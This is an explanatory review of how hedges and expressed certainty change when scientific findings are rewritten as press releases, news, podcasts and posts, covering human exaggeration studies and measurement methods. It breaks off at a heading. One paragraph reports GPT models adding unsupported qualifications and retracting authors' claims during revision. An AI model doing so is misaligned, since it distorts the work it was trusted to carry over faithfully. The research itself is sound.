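# Loss of hedges and uncertainty when language models convert text between genres

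## What hedges do and how a conversion can lose them

Genre conversion means rewriting a text in another form for another audience. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can turn a research paper into a news item, an explainer for laypeople, a script for two podcast hosts or a social media post. The original text, which might be an abstract, a news story or a radiology report, is the source text.

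People who check conversions usually start with faithfulness, which means checking whether the source text supports the statements in the conversion. Wrong numbers and invented facts are the obvious failures. Losing a hedge is a less obvious failure that can leave every number unchanged. For example, a paper's claim that a drug may help some patients becomes a news item's claim that the drug works. Journalists and press officers made this change long before language models existed, and scholars of rhetoric had described it by the mid-1980s.

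### How writers signal how sure they are

Writers express uncertainty mainly through hedges, which are words or phrases that lower their commitment to a claim, such as "may", "suggests" or "appears to". In *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, Hyland (2005) describes three functions of hedges in research articles. They make claims accurate, as when "X may cause Y" fits the state of knowledge but "X causes Y" would misstate it. They protect the writer, who loses less face if later work overturns the claim. They also show deference to expert readers, because "we suggest" treats them as colleagues who can judge the claim for themselves, as a flat assertion does not. A single "may" can serve all three functions, and Hyland concedes that it is often impossible to identify one motive for a given hedge.

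Hedges are common in research articles. Hyland counted 14.6 per 1,000 words in 56 articles from eight disciplines, or about 85 per paper. The rate varied widely between fields, with 20.0 in marketing and 8.2 in electrical engineering. Hedges were almost three times as common in research articles as in university textbooks from the same disciplines. That gap is mostly justified, since textbook authors write about claims their field has already accepted.

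Boosters, such as "clearly", "definitely" and "proves", raise the writer's commitment to a claim. In *Disciplines and Discourses*, Hyland found 5.8 boosters and 14.5 hedges per 1,000 words in a larger collection of 240 articles. Hyland distinguishes both from attitude markers, which express surprise, importance or frustration: "This is affect, not epistemology." Adding "remarkably" to "coffee may help" expresses surprise but doesn't make the claim more certain.

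Writers also signal uncertainty with caveats and attribution. A caveat explicitly states a limit on a claim, such as "this study cannot show cause". Attribution ("according to one small trial") ties a claim to its source and leaves the reader to weigh it. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups attribution with hedges and with verbs like "suggest", which do not commit the writer to what follows. "Researchers suggest" and "researchers discovered" both name a source, but a writer who chooses "discovered" vouches for the claim, because nobody can discover something false.

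Quantifiers and the past tense limit the scope of a claim. "The drug reduced heart attacks in these patients" covers only the people in the trial, and "the drug reduces heart attacks in some patients" extends the claim slightly beyond them. "The drug reduces heart attacks" is a generic, an unquantified statement about a whole category. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which is no longer a generic if "many" is added in front. Generics allow exceptions. As *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* points out, a single boy who ignores trucks disproves "all boys play with trucks" but not "boys play with trucks". A reader can therefore take a generic to cover some people or nearly everyone, and laypeople interpret generics more broadly than most scientists do.

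Expressed certainty is how sure a text sounds about a claim. Certainty distortion is a change in expressed certainty between source and conversion, called inflation if the conversion sounds surer and deflation if it sounds less sure. Belem and colleagues write it as *c*(conversion) − *c*(source), where *c* is a text's expressed certainty on a scale from 0 to 1, so a positive result means inflation. Values on that scale are best read as approximate. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages what range of belief various confidence phrases convey. They argue that people's understanding of such phrases is too fuzzy, and differs too much between languages, to assign each phrase a single number.

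### What a change of audience does

Fahnestock (1986), in *Accommodating Science*, compared research reports in the journal *Science* with short notices of the same work in a popular magazine from the same publisher. One pair concerns tropical bees that eat carrion. The biologist wrote that the bees "appear to hydrolyze" flesh with a secretion, described their traffic to and from a carcass as "suggesting" that they pass food to other workers, and added that nest mates "may then convert" it. The magazine writer dropped all three hedges and wrote that the bees coat the flesh with an enzyme, partly digest it, fly home and regurgitate it to their fellows. The magazine writer also called this the "only" species that cannot carry pollen, a claim the biologist had avoided.

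In one pair of texts about cheetahs, the geneticists named four other mammals with low genetic variation to make their result easier to believe. The magazine writer left those mammals out, which made the cheetah seem extraordinary.

Fahnestock attributes this to a change of genre that comes with the change of audience. A research report is an argument that an observation is valid, addressed to people who will look for its weak points. A popular article celebrates the observation by appealing to wonder or practical use, which is hard to do when the thing observed may not exist. Fahnestock draws a second explanation from classical rhetoric, which ordered the questions in a dispute as whether something happened, what caused it, whether it is good or bad, and what to do about it. General readers are interested in the later questions, which only make sense once the first has an answer.

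Fahnestock grades the change on a five-step scale borrowed from the sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar. Type 1 is open speculation. Type 2 includes hedges such as "may" or "suggests", and type 3 has a lighter qualification, sometimes only a citation. Type 4 is textbook fact, and type 5 is knowledge so familiar that insiders leave it unsaid. The bee passage goes from type 2 to type 4. Fahnestock chose the pairs by hand, so they illustrate how certainty grows but can't be used to estimate how often it does. Later researchers counted how often, some of them using a seven-step scale of causal wording.

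Even an accurate quotation can lose a hedge. In 1980 the psychologists Camilla Benbow and Julian Stanley began a sentence on sex differences in mathematics with "We favor the hypothesis that", and went on to admit that their data fitted numerous other hypotheses. Fahnestock shows that *Newsweek* quoted words from later in that sentence as Benbow and Stanley's conclusion, without the opening hedge.

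Scientists supply some of the extra certainty themselves. *Constructing proximity* (Hyland, 2010) compared 120 research articles with 120 popular ones and found the same removal of doubt in the popular articles, along with far more attitude markers. In one of its examples, a journal article reported an association between physical activity and the length of telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten with age. The *Science Daily* reporter kept a hedge, writing that active people "appear to be" biologically younger, but the researchers, quoted a line later, said that active adults "are biologically younger". In another, a paper on plant growth called a protein "potentially important", and one of the researchers then told the press that the discovery "will prove fundamental".

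Petrocelli (2024) compared 30 academic articles with their press releases and found that boosters prevail in the releases, but some hedges stay to maintain credibility.

### One invented finding in five forms

In an invented study, researchers asked 412 adults over 70 about their coffee drinking and falls. All the wordings in the two tables are also invented.

| Form | Invented text |
|---|---|
| Abstract sentence | In this observational study of 412 adults over 70, coffee drinkers reported fewer falls over a year than non-drinkers, which suggests a possible association between coffee and a lower risk of falling at this age, although the design cannot show cause. |
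| News lead | A daily coffee prevents falls in older people, researchers have found. |
| Plain explainer | Researchers asked 412 people over 70 about coffee and falls. The coffee drinkers fell less often. Coffee may keep older people steady by making them more alert. |
| Podcast exchange | One host reports that among 412 people over 70 the coffee drinkers had fewer falls. "So my second cup is basically fall insurance?" asks the other. "Exactly," the first replies, "and isn't that wonderful?" |
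| Social post | Coffee stops falls! Best health news of the year. Put the kettle on. |

The news lead keeps roughly the right age group but drops the hedges and the caveat, and it turns an association into a cause. The error in the explainer is harder to spot. The explainer contains a "may", so it would pass a quick check for hedges, but the "may" now qualifies a causal claim that the researchers never made. The podcast's opening report is accurate, but the first host later says "Exactly" to a causal claim about a listener of any age. The social post makes the same errors as the news lead and also gets the age group wrong.

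These versions show five separate changes, each of which can happen alone. The examples start from this short, careful summary: "In adults over 70, coffee drinking may go with fewer falls. An observational study cannot show cause."

| Change | The summary with only that change |
|---|---|
| Higher expressed certainty | In adults over 70, coffee drinking clearly goes with fewer falls. An observational study cannot show cause. |
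| Association turned into cause | In adults over 70, coffee drinking may prevent falls. An observational study cannot show cause. |
| Wider scope | In adults, coffee drinking may go with fewer falls. An observational study cannot show cause. |
| Dropped caveat | In adults over 70, coffee drinking may go with fewer falls. |
| Added enthusiasm | Good news for coffee lovers: in adults over 70, coffee drinking may go with fewer falls. An observational study cannot show cause. |

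Overgeneralisation means widening a conclusion to cover more people, settings or times than the source's conclusion does. Medical researchers use the term "spin" for reporting that makes a treatment look better than the trial's results support. Any of the five changes can produce spin, and so can the choice of which result to put first.

These changes can also be told apart in real texts. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses 800 pairs, each matching a finding from a paper with a human-written news report or tweet about it. Annotators labeled causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism separately. In one pair, the paper reports with high certainty a correlation between fathers' conversations about weight and adolescents' dieting. The public version says that parents who talk to kids about weight "could"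 cause eating disorders, a claim that is broader and more causal but less certain. Fahnestock describes a similar case involving a study of hormones and sexual orientation. The researchers warned that "a causal relation should not be inferred", but a magazine writer dropped the warning and wrote that biological factors "may" predispose someone to be homosexual.

The changes tend to occur together. Wührl and colleagues found wider scope together with heightened sensationalism in 196 pairs, and with raised certainty in 146. Certainty changed in both directions, with 15% of the findings that the papers stated as certain becoming uncertain and 13% of the uncertain ones becoming certain. These figures are rough because the annotators' agreement averaged only about 0.2 for causality, certainty and generality, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

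### Certainty, truth and calibration

The certainty a text expresses depends on its wording, so a conversion can overstate its source's certainty even when the claim is true. If a large trial showed next year that coffee prevents falls, "coffee prevents falls" would still overstate the invented abstract, because the researchers who questioned those 412 people had no grounds to say it.

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Judging calibration requires many claims and the right answers to all of them, so nobody can do it from one sentence.

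Wording also doesn't always match what a writer privately thinks. A sociologist told Hyland that "even when I'm uncertain I want to be behind what I say". Researchers estimate a language model's internal confidence by asking it the same question many times and seeing how often its answers conflict. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a score for how well a model's wording tracks that confidence. A score of 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the confidence, and 1 means they match perfectly. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

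A genre conversion is judged against its source text, because the converter is passing on somebody else's claim. In an example from Belem and colleagues, a radiology report gives a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone, and a paraphrase by the model Qwen3 attributes the space to the disease. The paraphrase is wrong even though the patient may well have the disease, because the radiologist did not commit to that diagnosis.

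By this standard, a conversion can be faithful and still overconfident if its source was overconfident, and there is some reason to worry about the sources. In *SciZoom* (2026), a collection of machine-learning papers from before and after the arrival of language models, hedging words in abstracts fell by 22.8%, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" held steady. The paper treats this pattern as consistent with models removing caution from authors' drafts, but the pattern does not prove that they did.

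### Harmless deletions and added doubt

Some hedges are redundant. In the coffee abstract, "suggests a possible association" could become "suggests an association" without losing anything that matters. Real examples can stack even more hedges. To get a tidy list of hedges, *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) instructed a model to reduce "might seem to likely be possibly related" to "might seem".

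Hedges that are only polite can also be removed. When James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA, they wrote that "it has not escaped our notice" that the structure suggests a possible copying mechanism. Fahnestock thinks the first readers almost certainly did not take the hedges at face value. A sensible test is whether removing a hedge would make the claim seem more likely or broader to an informed reader. But polite and substantive hedges use the same words, and if Hyland often cannot tell the motives apart, a model that sees only the abstract has little chance of doing so. When the motive is unclear, keeping the hedge adds only a word or two to the text.

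Lists of lost hedges also need careful reading because they can include words that don't mainly express uncertainty. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) lists under "removed hedges" a rewrite that dropped "weakly" from the description of an increase. "Weakly" describes the size of an effect more than anyone's confidence in it. The same list includes a rewrite that narrowed a finding about Eurasians to "Europeans and East Asians", so rewriting can shrink a claim's scope as well as widen it.

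A conversion can also add doubt that the source doesn't support. If a conversion of the coffee study ended "so nobody knows whether coffee drinkers fall less", it would drop the one thing the researchers observed. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, gave models 77 paragraphs from computer-science papers that predate ChatGPT and asked for revisions that would hold up under peer review. From GPT-5.5 on, OpenAI's models added clearly more qualifications unsupported by the paragraph than the originals contained. GPT-6-astra added the most and retracted 7.9% of the authors' claims outright. The effect disappeared when the models were asked only to polish the paragraph. These counts come from a model judge, a language model that scores or compares texts in place of human raters.

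Two doctoral students then checked a sample against the full papers. Of 60 added qualifications, both judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and three wrong. The retractions were more often warranted. Both students recognised 18 changes as retractions, and they agreed that 13 of these were warranted and one was unnecessary. In one needless change, GPT-6-astra wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification", although the authors had readability scores showing that summaries in the journal *eLife* simplify more.

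Liao and colleagues studied revision within one genre, so their rates are weak evidence about news items or podcasts. Their warranted retractions suggest, though, that a good conversion may not always be a faithful one, because the model moved away from the source and closer to the evidence. This is still deflation relative to the source, but an editor might want it as long as readers can tell the model's doubts from the authors'.

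## Press releases and news written by people

Fahnestock's hand-picked pairs cannot show how often people exaggerate. To find out, researchers collect the texts of one kind from one period and compare each with its source. A group at Cardiff University has done much of this work for health research in Britain, starting with texts from 2011.

The group focused particularly on press releases, the short announcements that universities and journals send to journalists. Journalists who have to write more stories in less time rely heavily on them. A finding is therefore often converted between genres twice, from paper to press release and then from press release to news story, and the scientists' own institution is often responsible for the first conversion.

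### A seven-step scale for causal wording

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 on research relevant to human health. They matched each release with its paper and found 668 news stories about the same research. Coders then checked whether the releases and news stories went beyond the paper by giving more direct advice, making causal claims about correlational results, or presenting results from animals or cells as results about people.

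For the causal claims they used a scale with seven steps. The examples are the researchers' own.

| Step | Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No statement | |
| 2 | Explicit statement of no relation | |
| 3 | Correlational | "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" |
| 4 | Ambiguous | "drinking wine linked to cancer risk" |
| 5 | Conditional causal | "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" |
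| 6 | Can cause | "drinking wine can increase cancer risk" |
| 7 | Unconditionally causal | "drinking wine increases cancer risk" |

Press officers and journalists put their main point first, so the coders took the main claim from the headline and the first two sentences. They compared it with the strongest statement in the paper's abstract or discussion, and counted a release as exaggerated if its main claim ranked higher on the scale. This rule is lenient to press officers, because a headline that says "can increase" doesn't count as exaggerated if the paper's discussion uses those words even once.

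The scale combines two of the changes that the coffee example treated separately. Going from step 3 to step 5 turns an association into a cause but adds a hedge, and going from step 5 to step 7 removes the hedge from a causal claim. The source text in the coffee example is at step 3, and the invented explainer, in which coffee "may keep older people steady", is at step 5. A coder would therefore record an exaggeration even though the explainer contains a "may".

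Sumner and colleagues found that 40% of 213 releases gave more direct advice than the corresponding paper, 33% of 182 made stronger causal claims, and 36% of 105 made unsupported inferences from animals or cells to humans. The denominators differ because many of the 462 releases contained no advice or did not concern animals, so the percentages can't be added up to a share of the total.

News stories were more likely to exaggerate when the press release did. For causal claims, 81% of stories exaggerated when the release had and 18% when it had not, an odds ratio of roughly 20. The corresponding percentages were 58% and 17% for advice, and 86% and 10% for inference to humans.

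These figures don't prove that releases cause exaggerated news. Some results may be easy for anyone to overstate, so a journalist who never saw the release would exaggerate them too. Sumner and colleagues concede this, but they also found quotations and study details in the news which indicated that journalists had used the releases. They hold scientists responsible for most of the exaggeration, because scientists usually help to draft a university's releases and approve them before they go out.

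### Journals, and the same universities again

Two later studies repeated the comparison. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, coded 534 releases from 2011 about papers in eight journals, including *The Lancet*, *Science* and *Nature*, along with 582 news stories. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, returned to the same 20 universities and sampled 348 releases from the first halves of 2014 and 2015. Two people coded every text in the 2019 study, compared with about a quarter of the texts in the earlier studies.

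| Releases | Kind of exaggeration | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated after such a release | News that exaggerated after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, 2011 | Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| | Causal claim | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| | Inference to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Journals, 2011 | Advice | 23% | 46% | 25% |
| | Causal claim | 21% | 80% | 26% |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Advice | 51% | 49% | 60% |
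| | Causal claim | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| | Inference to humans | 21% | 72% | 9% |

The results for causal claims were similar in all three samples. About four in five news stories exaggerated when the press release had exaggerated, compared with between a sixth and a quarter when it had not.

The results for advice are unstable, and the link between press releases and news disappeared in 2014–15. Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition of exaggerated advice is the reason. If a study associates chocolate with a lower risk of disease, a responsible journalist may add that readers shouldn't overindulge. The coders had to count this warning as exaggerated advice if it wasn't in the paper, even though it makes the story more cautious. Advice also has to change when it is written for patients instead of doctors. The 40% figure for advice is therefore weaker evidence of exaggeration than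 the 33% for causal claims.

University press releases became less likely to draw conclusions about humans from animal studies, plausibly because most of these universities signed an agreement in 2014 to be open about animal research, including in their press releases. Some researchers and press officers had told the Cardiff group that they used to leave the animals out to avoid drawing attention to their laboratories, so a good part of what looked like exaggeration in 2011 may have been a security measure.

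Journals exaggerated less in their press releases than universities did, even though scientists usually have less say in a journal's releases. This casts some doubt on the belief among some scientists that they restrain their press offices. Sumner and colleagues (2016) suggest that journals may face less competition for attention because reporters already follow the big journals' publication dates.

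### The later fall in causal overstatement

Press officers discussed the 2014 paper a lot after it came out that December. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, tested whether press officers' habits then changed. They compared releases from January to June 2014 with releases from the same months of 2015, from the same 20 universities and from the *BMJ*, which had published the 2014 paper. Software removed mentions of the year so that the coders wouldn't know which period a release came from.

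The share of releases with a causal overstatement fell from 28% in 2014 (95% confidence interval 16% to 45%) to 13% in 2015 (6% to 25%). The comparison uses only 98 releases, and the intervals are wide. A similar count for 2011 gave 19%, so 2014 may have been an unusually bad year. Bratton and colleagues raise this possibility and do not claim that the paper caused the fall.

The share of news stories that overstated fell from 30% to 20%, which was not a statistically significant change. The researchers show why a larger drop was unlikely. If news stories repeat a release's overstatement 70% of the time, and overstate 15% of the time when the release is careful, then a fall from 28% to 13% in the releases should lower the rate in the news from about 30% to about 22%. A drop of that size could easily go undetected in a study of this size.

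The 19% figure for 2011 and the earlier 33% figure come from the same university press releases. Between the two analyses, the group merged steps 3, 4 and 5 of the scale because readers in an experiment did not consistently rank "associated with", "linked to" and "might increase". Changing "is associated with" to "might increase" counted as an exaggeration in 2014 but does not on the newer scale. A human exaggeration rate quoted as a benchmark therefore needs to be reported with the scale used.

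A much larger study found a slower decline. In *Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained software to label the claims in 16,431 pairs of health papers and press releases from 2008 to 2020. The paper's conclusion was purely correlational in 6,244 of the pairs, and 22% of those releases made a direct causal claim. The rate was 25.3% for universities and 16.7% for journals, close to the ratio that the Cardiff group had found by hand. The overall rate fell slowly from 2010, with no sudden drop in 2014 or 2015. The releases came from many countries, so the data could hide a brief British improvement. Still, the trend makes it more likely that the Cardiff comparison reflected an ordinary fluctuation on top of a slow improvement.

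The problem persists in some fields. Eagle and Sherry (2026), in *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases*, examined 61 university and hospital releases about chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease found in people with repeated blows to the head. They gave two points to words such as "cause" and "increase", one to words such as "suggest" and "link", and none to words such as "associated", and averaged the points in each release and each abstract. The average was higher in the release than in the abstract in 39 cases. Eight releases were markedly more cautious than their abstracts.

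The method is crude because "increase" scores two points regardless of what is increasing. The release with the worst score in the sample contained only one word from the list, and its abstract contained two. The overall shift towards stronger wording is believable, but the ranking of individual releases is not very reliable.

### Caveats that reach the news

Few press releases from 2011 contained caveats such as the statement that a population study "cannot say definitively that sugary drinks raise your blood pressure". For their 2016 study, Sumner and colleagues pooled 996 university and journal releases from that year and found caveats in 15% of those that gave explicit advice and 14% of those that reported a correlational result.

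Journalists appear to copy caveats from press releases as well as exaggeration. When a release qualified its causal claim, 46% of the news stories carried a caveat, compared with 10% when the release had none. For advice, the figures were 47% and 8.5%.

In the same data, releases with caveats were no less likely to exaggerate than other releases, which is a reason not to treat a caveat as a sign of careful writing in general. A press officer can write in the headline that wine causes cancer and add much later that the study cannot show cause. A coder who looked only for caveats would pass that release despite its exaggerated headline.

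### A randomised trial with 312 press releases

To test whether news really follows the release, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, changed the releases themselves. Nine British press offices, at universities, journals and research funders, agreed to send in their health releases just before issuing them. The researchers assigned each of 312 releases at random to one of four groups:

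- For 64 releases they suggested a headline and main claims that fitted the design of the study. Observational studies got "may", "might", "linked" or similar wording, and experiments got "can cause" or a direct causal statement.
- For 79 releases they added a sentence about whether the design could show cause. A typical one explained that an observational study "does not allow us to conclude that drinking wine caused" extra cancers.
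- For 80 releases they did both.
- For 89 control releases they suggested only an irrelevant synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage".

The researchers left a release unchanged if its wording was already suitable. They didn't tell the press office which group a release was in, and the office could accept, edit or reject each suggestion before issuing the release as usual. The researchers then collected 2,257 news items from newspapers, websites and broadcasters. Two coders who knew neither the group nor the final wording of the release judged each item.

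The main analysis was by intention to treat, meaning it compared the groups as randomly assigned, whether or not a press office took the advice. Random assignment should roughly even out other differences between releases. In this analysis, 56% of news headlines matched the evidence when the researchers had meant to align the release, compared with 52% when they had not, a statistically significant difference. For the main claims in the body of the stories, the figures were 62% and 60%. Explicit statements about causality appeared in 15% of news items in the first group and 10% in the second. Neither of these last two differences was significant.

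The effect was small largely because the intervention changed so few releases. Of the 144 releases due for alignment, 55 already had suitable wording and 30 made no causal claim. Press offices rejected the suggestions for 24 more, so the trial altered only 35. They received 22 suggestions for headlines and accepted nine.

Among releases about observational studies, 70% of headlines were already cautious in the control groups, which had no alignment, compared with 76% in the groups with alignment. Press officers had become more cautious since 2014 and 2015, perhaps because they knew that researchers were watching, or because offices that volunteer for such a trial were changing anyway. A gap of six percentage points between releases could hardly produce a large gap in the news.

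Adams and colleagues therefore also ran an as-treated analysis, which ignores the random assignment and groups the releases by the wording journalists saw. This analysis found large differences. News headlines matched the evidence in 60% of cases when the release's headline did and in 32% when it did not. For main claims, the figures were 67% and 39%. A statement about causality appeared in 20% of news items when the release had one and in under 1% when it did not.

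But once releases are sorted by their final wording, the comparison is no longer randomized. Press officers who choose cautious headlines may work on different topics, with different scientists, and send their releases to more careful reporters. A modest result may also lead to modest headlines in both the release and the newspaper without either writer copying the other. The as-treated figures are therefore correlational, like those of 2014, although Adams and colleagues point out that the link is easy to explain because journalists read press releases. The evidence for copying is strongest for caveats. Journalists almost never added an explicit statement about causality on their own, so when one appears in both the release and the story, copying is the obvious explanation.

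Nearly all of the improvement in headlines came from the group that received both interventions, where 62% of headlines matched the evidence. In the group that received only the alignment, 49% did, slightly fewer than the 52% among the controls. The trial was too small to compare single groups reliably, so this may be due to chance. Still, the significant result is only weak evidence that rewording a headline is enough by itself.

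### Whether caution costs coverage

Scientists and press officers might accept all this and still exaggerate if they believed cautious releases get no coverage. In the 2014 study, releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story 57% of the time, compared with 50% for releases without them. The gaps for exaggerated advice and exaggerated inference to humans were also seven points. None of the three gaps was statistically significant, but their confidence intervals reached above 20 points, so the study was too small to rule out a real advantage.

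Later results are mixed on whether exaggeration increases news coverage. Among the journal releases, those with exaggerated advice got less coverage than the others (34% against 53%), while those with exaggerated causal claims got somewhat more (66% against 49%, though the interval for the difference just includes zero). In the 2014–15 sample, the figures for causal claims were 57% and 56%. Bratton and colleagues also describe a Dutch study of 129 university releases from 2015, in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news, though the lower end of that estimate was 1.02, barely above no difference. Exaggeration may bring a little extra coverage in some places, but nobody has found a large or consistent benefit.

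Caveats did not clearly reduce news coverage. In the pooled releases from 2011, 63% of those with a caveat on a causal claim made the news, compared with 47% of those without one. For advice, the figures were 48% with a caveat and 56% without, but the numbers were small. In the randomised trial, 53% of releases in the groups assigned to receive a statement about causality got coverage, compared with 56% in the other groups, which is not a significant difference. When the researchers sorted the releases by their final wording, 66% of those with a statement got coverage, compared with 52% of those without.

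Caveats do not necessarily attract journalists. Press officers may add them mainly to stories they already expect to do well, as the 2014 study by Sumner and colleagues suggests. Bratton and colleagues summarise an experiment that avoids this problem. Trainee journalists judged the newsworthiness of releases that were identical except for the strength of the causal claim and the presence of a caveat. Neither appeared to affect which stories they picked. When asked for their reasons, they mostly mentioned the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience. The trainees were not working editors, but their answers are consistent with the figures from real newsrooms.

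The Cardiff group also worried in 2016 that journalists might start ignoring caveats if every release contained one. The trial offers a hint of this. About half of its releases on observational studies had an explicit caveat, and a fifth of the resulting news items repeated it, compared with nearly half of the news stories in the 2011 data. However, the coders in the trial looked for a narrower kind of statement, so the two rates are not strictly comparable.

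### Certainty, scope and tone in news and tweets

The Cardiff studies are about health and measure certainty only through causal wording. Wührl and colleagues cover biology, computer science, medicine and psychology, and their separate labels show which changes are most common when people report a finding.

| Change from paper to report | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, or no relation, becomes cause | 14.2% | 12.4% |
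| Higher certainty | 33.0% | 32.9% |
| Broader claim | 42.5% | 67.4% |
| Narrower claim | 28.5% | 16.5% |
| Clearly more sensational | 39.6% | 50.6% |

Scope changed most often, especially on Twitter, where two thirds of the findings became broader. The change from correlation to cause, which the Cardiff group studied most closely, is the rarest in the table. Certainty rose equally often in news and tweets, most often by a small step from "somewhat certain" to "certain". Computer science stood out from the other fields, with certainty rising in 43.5% of its pairs, so rates from health news may not apply to technology reporting.

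The sample probably makes reporting look worse than it is. Wührl and colleagues wanted subtle changes, so they left out reports that were almost identical to the paper, which are the most likely to have kept its hedges. The equal certainty figures for news and tweets are also open to doubt, because certainty rose more in tweets than in news when the researchers ran their own classifier on about 107,000 further pairs.

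Another large study contradicts the usual claim that findings sound more certain in the news. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, trained a model on human ratings of how certain a finding sounds and applied it to 6,586 findings that appeared both in a paper's abstract and in a news report about that paper. After they controlled for field, sentence length, readability and other factors, the news versions sounded less certain than the abstracts.

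The news stories seem to have scored lower on certainty partly because the journalists often made numbers vaguer, for example with "roughly", which does not mislead readers much. But the journalists also tended to drop the scientists' own expressions of doubt about a result. A news story can therefore score lower on certainty overall while omitting the more important hedge about the result.

The matching method may also have affected the result. Pei and Jurgens paired sentences that shared at least three content words and a good part of their vocabulary, so they will have missed findings that a journalist rewrote completely. They also identified findings in the news by looking for reporting verbs, which leaves out flat statements such as "coffee prevents falls". Both choices exclude the kind of sentence in which Fahnestock saw hedges disappear, though this doesn't show that their result is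 wrong.

Estimates of how often people distort certainty depend heavily on how the distortion is measured. Human annotators found a change in certainty in 60% of Wührl and colleagues' pairs. The model judge that Belem and colleagues built to test language models found such changes in 23.9% of human-written news versions from the same collection.

News about randomised trials raises fewer problems of causal wording, because a trial can show cause, but journalists still leave out the limits. *Critical Gaps in Medical Research Reporting by Online News Media* (Heston, 2024) compared 50 trials in leading medical journals with one online news report on each. The conclusions agreed in 43 cases. In the other seven, the journalist overstated the result in ways similar to the coffee example. One report extended a finding from a single age group to all ages. Another kept the paper's "might" about a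 supplement and heart problems in its text but dropped it in the headline. Only 14 of the 50 reports mentioned any limitation of the trial. The sample is small and Heston was the study's only author, but some coding errors would not close the gap between the 86% of reports with accurate conclusions and the 28% that mentioned a limitation.

### The paper as a baseline

Most of these studies take the paper as the baseline, so they measure what press officers and journalists add to it rather than how far the news departs from the evidence. The papers themselves often overstate the evidence. When Bratton and colleagues selected 168 releases on correlational research for their 2020 study, they estimated that 40% of the papers already contained a causal claim. They set those papers aside because a press officer who repeats an overstatement has not added one, though the overstatement still reaches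 newspaper readers.

Spin in reports of medical trials shows the same pattern. Sumner and colleagues cite an earlier study of 41 news stories about randomised trials, in which only four contained spin that was absent from the paper's abstract. Many of the stories still misled readers about the trials' results, mostly by repeating spin that the scientists had put in their abstracts.

A press release that is firmer than its paper may still be right, because some authors write too cautiously, perhaps to satisfy a reviewer. The Cardiff coders were not experts in every field and did not try to judge this. They assume that such cases are rare because the pressure to publish pushes authors towards the strongest claim they can defend. A preliminary survey partly supports this assumption, since a surprising number of scientists admitted that their own press releases went further than the science justified.

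The randomised trial by Adams and colleagues used a different baseline, comparing each headline with the design of the study it reported and disregarding the paper's wording. By that standard, a journalist can be more accurate than the scientists by writing "linked to" where an observational paper has "causes". Excessive caution also counts as an error, such as "may" in a headline about a successful experiment. A weakness of the standard is that it treats all observational research alike. The case that smoking causes lung cancer rests largely on observational studies, so a coder who followed the rule strictly would mark "smoking causes cancer" as an overstatement.

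## How changes in certainty are measured

The Cardiff coders read every text themselves, which is too slow for testing several language models on hundreds of texts each, so researchers have automated the comparison. Their methods range from counting words to using a language model to judge the texts, and two methods can give different results for the same pair of texts.

### Counting hedges

The simplest method counts hedges in the source text and in the converted text. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) contains a typical word list, with 12 entries for hedges, such as "might", "perhaps" and every form of "seem", and 7 for boosters, such as "clearly". The program matches only whole words, so it doesn't count the "may" in "maybe". It also skips a match if a negation such as "not" appears in the three words before it, because "not clearly" isn't a booster.

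Counting hedges from a fixed list is reproducible, and the listed words usually do express uncertainty, but the count misses any hedge that isn't on the list. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) notes that hedge detection depends heavily on the domain. Radiologists, for example, hedge with "concerning for" and "cannot exclude", and doctors sometimes write only a question mark.

A sentence can also express doubt without any hedge word. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens compared hedge counts, based on Hyland's list, with people's ratings of how certain a finding sounds, and found a correlation of only 0.55. One sentence in their data, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", expresses strong doubt but contains no listed hedge. Hedge words alone did not usefully predict the ratings,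 largely because few findings contain a hedge at all.

Counting hedges also doesn't show which claim each one qualifies. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, solve this for clinical notes by recording each hedge with the condition it qualifies, such as "possible" with "pneumonia". They sort these pairs into five levels of certainty: certainly absent, probable, possible, undetermined, and something to check for. A program then looks for the same condition in the converted text and compares the levels. The collection has 9,184 pairs from 1,200 documents. Two reviewers with medical backgrounds checked 891 pairs and judged 82% correct on average.

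The benchmark's five levels do not include conditions that the doctor states are definitely present, so it can't detect when a conversion casts doubt on a firm diagnosis. It finds little added hedging, but this is weak evidence that models rarely make claims less certain.

### Classifiers that score one sentence

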